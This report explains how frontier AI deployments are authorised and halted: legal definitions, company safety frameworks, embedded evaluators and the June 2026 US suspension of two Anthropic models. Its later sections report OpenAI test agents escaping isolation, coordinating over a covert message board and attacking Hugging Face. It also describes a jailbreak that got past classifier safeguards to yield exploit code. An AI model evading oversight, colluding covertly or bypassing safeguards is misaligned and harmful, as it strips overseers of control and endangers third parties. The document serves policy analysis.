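# Who authorises the deployment of powerful AI systems, and who can halt them

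## What does it mean to authorise or halt an AI deployment?

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable yet built. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build them, and people use them through chat applications, programming tools and other companies' software. Deploying a model, or a system built around one, means making it available to the public, to chosen customers or only to the company's own staff. Authorising a deployment means allowing the model or system to be used or to remain in use, and halting it means stopping that use fully or partly, temporarily or permanently. Company executives, regulators, ministers and judges each hold some of these powers, and the division varies considerably between countries.

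The ordinary words for authorising and halting a deployment are imprecise. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone; Fable 5 came back on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The order was legally an export-licence requirement, but its effect was a suspension. Anthropic objected to it as "recalling a commercial model" in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

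### Model, system and product

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) examines how the terms "model" and "system" are used, based on a screening of 896 academic papers and a review of more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. It finds the boundary between them ambiguous. Most official definitions derive from a few texts by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and definitions of "AI system" outnumber those of "AI model" by 83 to 43. The paper proposes that a model consists of its architecture and its trained parameters (the weights, which are numbers set during training). A system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs.

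The EU AI Act's *Recital 97*, part of the preamble to the European Union's main AI law, makes a similar distinction, under which a model becomes a system once someone adds parts such as a user interface. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system because it combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. European Commission guidance says that AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools, usually count as systems too.

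A product is the system a customer gets under a brand name, with particular safeguards, prices and terms. Several products can use the same model. Anthropic explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

An order can apply to an AI model or to a system built on it, and this determines which problems the order can fix. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train the underlying model, GPT-3.5. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that this changed only the system, although the data may already have influenced the model. They also describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of the AlienChat application of producing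 obscene material, because components of the application, not the underlying model, had elicited it. An order against the model would have affected every other product built on it.

Whether a halt can work depends on where the model's weights are. A hosted model runs on the computers of its provider or a cloud company, and users reach it over the internet, so the provider can cut off access. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. Even if ordered to, the developer cannot recall copies that other people have already downloaded.

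### The stages at which someone can say no

The first stage is training, which is sensitive to rules on access to computing power because the main training run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If permission is refused at this stage, the model is never built. Legislators have mostly used training to decide which models a law covers rather than to block models. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute listed in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

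Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model before or without any outside release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that the most advanced systems will first be used inside the companies that make them. Many legal duties begin after this stage. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. It covers internal use separately, by requiring large developers to send summaries of risk assessments to a state office, by default every three months. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines "placing on the market" as first making a system or model available on the Union market, but "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. Recital 97 exempts some purely internal uses of a company's own model but adds that models with systemic risk, the most capable class, should always be subject to the relevant duties, which leaves room to argue about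 how the exemption applies to those models.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) attributes the difficulty to rules borrowed from product markets, where development ends before sale begins and the risk comes from outside use. A company may change an internal system continually, so a one-time check soon becomes outdated, and outsiders see few signs of the changes. However, *AI Behind Closed Doors* found that in most of the rules it examined, "deploy" could be read more broadly than public or commercial release. That reading is possible only where the legislature has left the word's meaning open, which California's did not.

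A limited preview gives only selected customers access to a model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 this way in June 2026. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Under SB 53, giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate a model does not count as deployment, so a preview for testers may not count either.

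General release opens the model to anyone who accepts the terms. Keeping it in operation afterwards is also a decision, but one that is easy to overlook because nobody has to announce it. Providers continue to change models after release. California requires a new transparency report for a substantially modified frontier model, and the EU AI Act has a category of "substantial modification" for changes that the provider's original legal check did not foresee.

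### Permissions, from weakest to strongest

A prior approval rule makes deployment unlawful until an authority approves it. An after-the-fact power lets an authority restrict, suspend or withdraw something already deployed. For example, a new medicine needs prior approval, whereas a regulator can order a toaster off the shelves but doesn't have to approve it first.

In the weakest form of permission, which is hardly permission at all, a company publishes a safety plan saying how it tests for severe risks and what it does about them, then releases the model on its own judgement. SB 53 requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish such a plan and follow it. Legislators also agree most on this approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine state bills, international codes and industry proposals, found a published plan,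 risk assessment and risk mitigation in every one.

Under a notification requirement, a company must tell an authority that it plans a release, has found a risk or has had an accident, but the authority does not have to act. The US voluntary framework for frontier models goes further. Companies may give the government early access for up to 30 days before broader release, according to Fortune's (2026) description of the executive order behind the framework. Officials can use that time to test the model, but companies can legally decline to take part.

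Registration puts a named system and a responsible company on an official list. It is effectively a licence if the registrar can refuse an entry and an unlisted system may not lawfully run.

Under the EU AI Act, a conformity assessment is the process of showing whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Sometimes the maker does the assessment, and sometimes a "notified body" does, which is an outside organisation that a national authority has designated for the work. Self-assessment is not prior approval, because no authority has to approve the system, although selling it without the assessment would break the law. Assessment by an outside body that can withhold a certificate is much closer to prior approval.

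Under a licensing system, the authority decides case by case and can refuse a licence, attach conditions to it or revoke it. OpenAI argued for licensing powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS. Licensing also lets the authority bargain with developers. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to the terms quoted by 9to5Mac.

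### Halts, from weakest to strongest

| Form of halt | Who decides | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| Request | An official asks; the company decides | Whatever the company agrees to hold back |
| Voluntary withdrawal | The company | Its own product, until it changes its mind |
| Restriction to some users | The company or an authority | Use by everyone outside the permitted group |
| Temporary suspension | The company or an authority | All use, until a date or until the company meets conditions |
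| Recall | An authority, or the company itself | Use by customers who already have the system |
| Permanent ban | A legislature or an authority | All use, with no planned return |
| Court injunction | A judge | Whatever the order names, on pain of contempt of court |

The ranking is rough, because a halt can be strong in one respect and weak in another. An injunction is more binding than anything above it in the table, but a judge may use one to stop only a single feature. A request is not binding, but it can still delay a flagship model. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request to an American AI company before a launch. OpenAI complied but said it did not want this kind of access process to become the "long-term default", Fortune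 reported. It released the model generally weeks later, once the White House had cleared it.

The EU AI Act distinguishes between withdrawing an AI system and recalling it. Withdrawal keeps a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market, while recall means getting back, taking out of service or disabling a system that organisations already have. The distinction comes from physical goods, which may be in a warehouse or already in people's homes. The provider of a hosted model can do both at once by switching it off.

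Legislators have been more reluctant to require a shutdown capability than to require developers to publish plans. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

### When a decision is accountable

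A power to stop a model is a form of control. Whether anyone has to answer for using it, or for failing to, is a separate question of accountability. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, gives the standard account. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a parliament, a court, an auditor, a professional body or, less certainly, an interest group.

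Two features of the definition matter for AI. First, publishing information is not enough, because no particular forum has to examine it. Second, the actor must face possible consequences, though they need not follow in every case. These range from fines to bad publicity to a veto over the actor's decision, and someone other than the forum may impose them, as when an ombudsman exposes a failure and parliament acts on it. Some scholars would drop the requirement for possible consequences and count reporting and debate as sufficient. Bovens keeps it because it separates being held to account from handing over information without commitment.

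Suppose a company called Larkfield tests a hosted model, Plover, and finds that about one attempt in fifty gets it to help break into a hospital's network. Larkfield adds a filter, judges the remaining risk acceptable and releases Plover to the public. The law requires Larkfield to publish a safety plan and send a state agency a summary of its tests.

That looks like an actor, a forum and an obligation. But there would be no forum if Larkfield had kept Plover for its own engineers and the law counted only outside release. There would be no obligation if the summary were a courtesy, since Larkfield could stop sending it. The plan may describe the testing in general but give no reason for tolerating one in fifty, in which case it informs without justifying anything. It can also be hard to tell whose conduct is in question, because Larkfield trained the model, a cloud company runs it, and a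 third firm sold the application that the intruder used. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands.

The agency may also be unable to ask useful questions, because it lacks engineers or because the most revealing pages of the summary are redacted. (SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.) If no rule sets how many failures are too many, the agency has no standard to judge by and can only express unease. If it can neither impose a penalty nor refer the case to someone who can, Larkfield may carry on regardless.

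If the agency orders Plover offline, it becomes the actor, and Larkfield, its customers and the public may want to know why. The same elements can be missing when an agency halts a system. Anthropic complained in June 2026 that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern behind it, which, in Bovens's terms, is a decision without an explanation.

### Six questions to ask of any power to halt

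1. Who holds it? A chief executive answers to a board, a minister to a legislature, and a judge to a higher court, so the holder largely settles who can ask for reasons.
2. What triggers it? The trigger may be a breach of a rule, an accident, a test result or simply an official's opinion that the risk is too high. A power that needs a breach is useless against a dangerous model whose maker has broken no rule.
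3. What proof does it need? Suspicion is enough for some orders. For others the authority must document a violation, or persuade a court that serious harm is close.
4. How fast does it act? The June 2026 order reached Anthropic at 5.21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect at once. California gives developers 15 days merely to report most critical safety incidents.
5. Whom does it reach? An order may bind the developer but not the cloud company, or cover the public product and leave internal use alone. It may also stop at a national border that the model's users do not notice.
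6. How is it reviewed or ended? Some orders lapse on a fixed date and others last until the company meets stated conditions. Where a company can appeal, much depends on whether the order stays in force in the meantime. The hold on GPT-5.6 ended after technical testing and talks between officials and OpenAI executives, according to DW, without an appeal or a court ruling.

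## Who inside an AI company decides that a model may be released?

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, senior managers decide whether to release a model, following a safety framework that their company wrote and published. The framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for, what level of ability requires extra protection, and who judges whether the protection is good enough. California's SB 53 leaves most of these choices to the developer.

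### From test results to a signature

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025 and was still in force in September 2026. Staff first test a model for abilities that could cause severe harm, mainly in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research itself, then compare the results with two thresholds. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model at the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

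OpenAI staff then write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from several departments, reviews both reports, judges how much risk remains and recommends whether to deploy the model. OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendation, so the group cannot stop a release by itself. A board committee oversees the leadership's decision.

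Earlier versions of Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, tied each level of dangerous capability to required safeguards. They also created a Responsible Scaling Officer, to whom staff could anonymously report suspected breaches. The third version, from February 2026, relies more on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models and its protections against them. Management still decides whether to release a model, but an amendment in April gave a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a role in the external review of these reports.

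Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, centres on capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without further mitigation. Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests to detect when a model is nearing one of these levels. The developers then prepare safeguards and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind (2025) says that a corporate governance body reviews the safety case and that general release follows only if that body approves. Google (2026) identifies Google DeepMind's Launch Review as the forum that approves model releases.

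Launch Review can therefore refuse a release, but it is part of the company. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the framework's latest version, praises the tougher security standard but criticises the thin governance section and limited external accountability. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary listed company, and has no publicly known equivalent of the bodies that OpenAI and Anthropic set up to oversee their managers.

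### The committee that can overrule OpenAI's managers

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter, and left the nonprofit in control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this on conditions recorded in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and a parallel Delaware statement.

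OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general give the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee power to require safety measures, including halting a model's release. The committee's members come from the nonprofit's board, and its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. Neither attorney general gained a veto over individual models. They receive regular meetings and advance notice of certain corporate changes, and if OpenAI broke the agreements, they would have to act through them.

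Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, without any pushback. He said it had also caused other delays by asking for more information before a final review. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and campaigners who criticised the restructuring, quotes this testimony in an audit of OpenAI's compliance and calls it encouraging. OpenAI has not said which models were involved or why.

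The same audit gives reasons to doubt the committee's independence. Everyone else on the nonprofit's board also sat on the company's board in September 2026. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a requirement for at least two nonprofit-only directors, including the committee's chair, within a year. Ten months into that year, OpenAI had appointed two new directors, but each joined both boards and runs a company that is a prominent OpenAI customer. The auditors also found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. Its members are part-time, and OpenAI has not published the contract behind their approval right or explained which decisions count as "safety and security".

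These criticisms come from a campaigning group, and some concern what OpenAI hasn't disclosed rather than what it has done wrong. Still, a part-time committee without staff depends on managers to tell it when there is something to stop.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trust works mainly through Anthropic's board. Under the terms Anthropic published in 2023, the trustees have no financial stake in the company, choose their own successors and elect a share of the directors that grows to a majority. They could in principle install a board that would overrule the chief executive on a release, but this would be slow, and the trust has no publicly known power to halt a particular model. A large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. The 2023 terms predate Anthropic's public share offering of 19 November 2026.

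The April 2026 amendment lets the trust request an external review of a Risk Report, according to Anthropic's record of policy changes. Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers and must brief the trust regularly. These changes give the trustees better information, which they would need before using their power over the board. The trustees are not known to have stopped or delayed a release.

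### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company to stop training more powerful models if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, regardless of what competitors did. Training could resume once the safeguards caught up. The third version of the policy dropped this unilateral commitment. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as keeping what had worked while making the company's decisions more transparent and accountable.

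Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It also thought that a single company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards without government help.

The argument is reasonable, but it would justify dropping almost any unilateral promise once keeping it became difficult. It better supports a rule that binds every developer, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since asked for legislation.

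Critics brought up the decision again as Anthropic prepared to sell shares. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The nonprofit accused Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 within a week. Signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so the signatures are evidence of wide distrust of Anthropic's position but not of agreement on what it should do instead.

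### Outside evaluators with a desk in the building

Both companies have recently let outsiders check their work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, were getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but that evaluators could see the information and publish their conclusions. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that six METR staff took up the role and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings.

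However, Anthropic can redact the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore cannot check the conclusions themselves, though METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe in general terms which important evidence was missing.

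OpenAI followed on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out a procedure for each, including the scope of the work, disputes and publication. Their access is narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can examine a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves which Transluce staff take part, but does not pay for their time.

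Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to undermine the controls on them during training, testing and internal use. Apollo has a team of six for the study, which lasts four months. Apollo is allowed to explain publicly the limits on its work, and it regards this permission as an essential term of the deal.

The programme disappointed people who had believed Sam Altman's promise in September to give evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standard yet exists for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to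 more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of groups and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to let them in, but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge.

None of these evaluators can stop a release. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Gyges also questions METR's independence, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies.

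Gyges is right about authority, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. But an evaluator can still give outsiders a reason to act by publishing its findings, provided that some of them have the power to do so. METR's November report on Anthropic, for example, led some campaigners to call for new regulation of AI that builds more powerful AI, according to NPR.

### Does self-regulation work?

The main argument for leaving these decisions to the companies is that they know the most and can act fastest. OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in August 2026 is good evidence for this. On 7 August the company concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. It had already suspended some research workloads after a security incident in July, and it now extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with software tools. It also paused one kind of training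 for two weeks on the latest models meant for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches. After the most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

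No regulator ordered any of this. An outside agency would probably not have known what Astra could do, and could hardly have held a hearing in half an hour. OpenAI went further in September. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers be required to write structured safety documentation before continuing any major training run of this kind. Several senior managers would review the documentation, and each should be able to veto the training, according to *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. A single safety executive could then stop a run that everyone else wanted. These are early guidelines, and OpenAI expects to change them.

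The events behind the pause are also the best evidence against self-regulation. In July, OpenAI models that were being tested escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had not been running the monitoring on those models because it had underestimated what they could do, according to the chief scientist's account in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's expertise did not prevent the mistake, and the company could act quickly only after somebody noticed the problem.

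A company can also rewrite its own rules just as they start to matter. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not yet specify safeguards for a model at the Critical threshold, so it called for an update before any model got there. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and, in its *Path to Astra*, designated the model Critical on 1 September. It had still not updated the framework, according to Not For Private Gain, which describes the safeguards as improvised. OpenAI did describe specific protections, including isolated test environments and stronger security for the model's weights, but there was no earlier standard for judging whether they were enough. Astra reached customers that autumn.

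Competition can also loosen the rules. Fortune (2025) reported that the April 2025 revision allowed OpenAI to consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above medium risk. Such a clause lets the least cautious developer influence everyone else's standards, the same problem Anthropic gave as its reason for abandoning the pause. The teams behind the rules can change as well. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

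Companies sometimes strengthen their rules when they rewrite them. OpenAI's August changes made its monitoring stricter, and Anthropic's April amendment gave its trust more responsibilities. But outsiders cannot rely on a strict rule remaining in place when following it would mean giving up a launch.

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies reportedly have models far more powerful than their public ones, which have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

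The report doesn't establish how many employees hold these views, and neither company has released the tests in question. But it suggests that the people best placed to judge the models disagree about them. Under the current frameworks, managers settle that disagreement. Anthropic's managers now answer to new public shareholders, and OpenAI's are reportedly planning its own share offering.

### Models that stay inside the company

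Axios also found staff debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The Hugging Face incident supports this, because the models involved were still in testing and OpenAI had made no release decision that anyone could have vetoed.

Not For Private Gain reconstructs the events from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports. About 1,200 AI agents, which OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another, found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. They had been using an improvised message board since 12 May. On 27 June, responders at OpenAI linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests did not need to be stopped. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its hacking tests three days later. About 700 agents later took part in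 the attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and realised it only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

Several people at OpenAI could have halted this without a regulator's permission. Nobody outside the company knew enough to ask them to. It is not publicly known whether the Safety and Security Committee knew about the earlier warnings.

Outside checks miss internal deployment partly because companies' compliance documents follow the law, and so tend to concentrate on outside release. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet its obligations in California and Europe, largely covers models deployed externally. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does cover internal deployment, but the company adopted it voluntarily. Of the two, only the narrower *Frontier Governance Framework* exposes OpenAI to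 a penalty under California law if the company fails to follow it.

Testing has also mostly focused on release. Evaluators used to receive the finished model shortly before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Before launch, a model may spend months working inside the company, where it could interfere with its successor's training. The danger also depends on factors like whether the company's monitoring covers every use and how staff respond to an alarm, which a test of the model alone cannot measure.

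There are some partial exceptions. Google DeepMind extended its safety case reviews in September 2025 to large internal rollouts of models that reach certain capability levels, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), but it uses its own reviewers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined several companies' most capable internal models on a schedule independent of launches, which fits the problem better. However, the companies took part voluntarily and approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

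Transluce, one of OpenAI's new evaluators, is allowed to study an internal-only model but not to publish results about it. It reports its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee, whose mandate covers both the development and deployment of models. If OpenAI kept its most powerful models in-house, the committee's part-time directors would be the main readers of that evidence outside management, and they would have to decide whether to use their powers on a model that the public might not know existed.

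## How did the US government take two Anthropic models offline in June 2026?

The US Commerce Department used export law to take Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline. On 12 June 2026 it imposed a licence requirement that covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not identify them, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the requirement on 30 June. No US government had previously used export controls to cut off an AI model that the public was already using.

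### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government about the plan several times and heard no objection. In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to Anthropic said that the government had helped to test Fable 5 and had approved its release.

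The shutdown followed a warning from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that supplies much of its computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon called administration officials about the jailbreak on the evening of Thursday 11 June. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. It is unclear whether Amazon acted on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

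On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. According to an Anthropic source, a government caller gave the company 90 minutes at 1 p.m. to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" but not describing it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls that the jailbreak was narrow. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, reportedly told him he was making a bad decision. The Commerce Department's letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m., and users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

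Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence, "until further notice", before exporting the models anywhere or giving them to any "foreign person", and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, which included some of Anthropic's staff. Americans could lawfully have kept using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to identify them. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) noted that Anthropic soon changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. That might let it comply with a similar order without cutting off Americans.

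### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, a White House adviser and the administration's former "AI czar", gave the government's side on X the next day. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had got past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities, and that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks said the government had then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the problem, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He also denied that the restriction was connected to Anthropic's earlier disputes with the administration, including the Pentagon's decision to label the company a "supply chain risk".

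Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only routine defensive work. It tried the examples from Amazon's report on other models, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack.

Anthropic's argument depends partly on how its safeguards work. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check the requests to Fable 5 and its answers, and block those that look harmful. Anthropic had set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, so a jailbreak can get past a classifier and still reach only material inside that margin. Anthropic considered Amazon's finding a case of this kind. A "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour, would be far more serious,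 and Anthropic knew of none for Fable 5 at the end of June. It accepted that probably no developer can prevent all jailbreaks, but said that withdrawing models over narrow ones would stop practically every new release in the industry.

Some outside experts agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender might ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

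In both accounts, officials asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down and Anthropic declined. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw it voluntarily. The two sides disagreed about how to measure the danger. Anthropic looked at what the jailbreak had produced. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set, which suggests that officials were more worried about the capabilities the safeguards were meant to block. On that view, even a minor jailbreak is alarming because someone may find a more serious one. Anthropic itself had kept an earlier version of Mythos from general release in April because of its hacking abilities.

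Anthropic's evidence is more specific than the government's, but Anthropic ran the tests itself and was eager to get its product back online. The government is not known to have published any technical evidence. According to Nolan, Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but could not establish the basis for this suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

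The Commerce Department has its own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Jeffrey Kessler heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which is in charge of export controls. In July he told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, S&P Global (2026) reported. But Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is not known to have published its own view. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's testers thought well of the same safeguards that the order treated as inadequate. This leaves the evaluation Kessler cited unexplained, but it doesn't prove the order baseless, because strong safeguards may still leave too much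 risk around a very capable model.

### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. Tom Brown, a co-founder, dealt with Lutnick while Amodei stayed in the background, which reduced friction, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026).

Mythos 5 returned first. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for organisations named in an annex to his letter, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* puts the number at around 100 organisations. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but officials could vet each organisation that received it, whereas Fable 5 was open to anyone. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at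 any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, while Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5. In his letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, cooperate on releases and report malicious activity, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

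Anthropic described its own commitments in more detail. It promised to give government testers early access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards, and to provide staff to help with the testing. It said it would quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and show them its threat reports before publication. It also offered teams and computing power for joint research, and said it would work towards a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

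The fix was a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests during ordinary programming more often than before, so the restored product was slightly more restrictive for customers.

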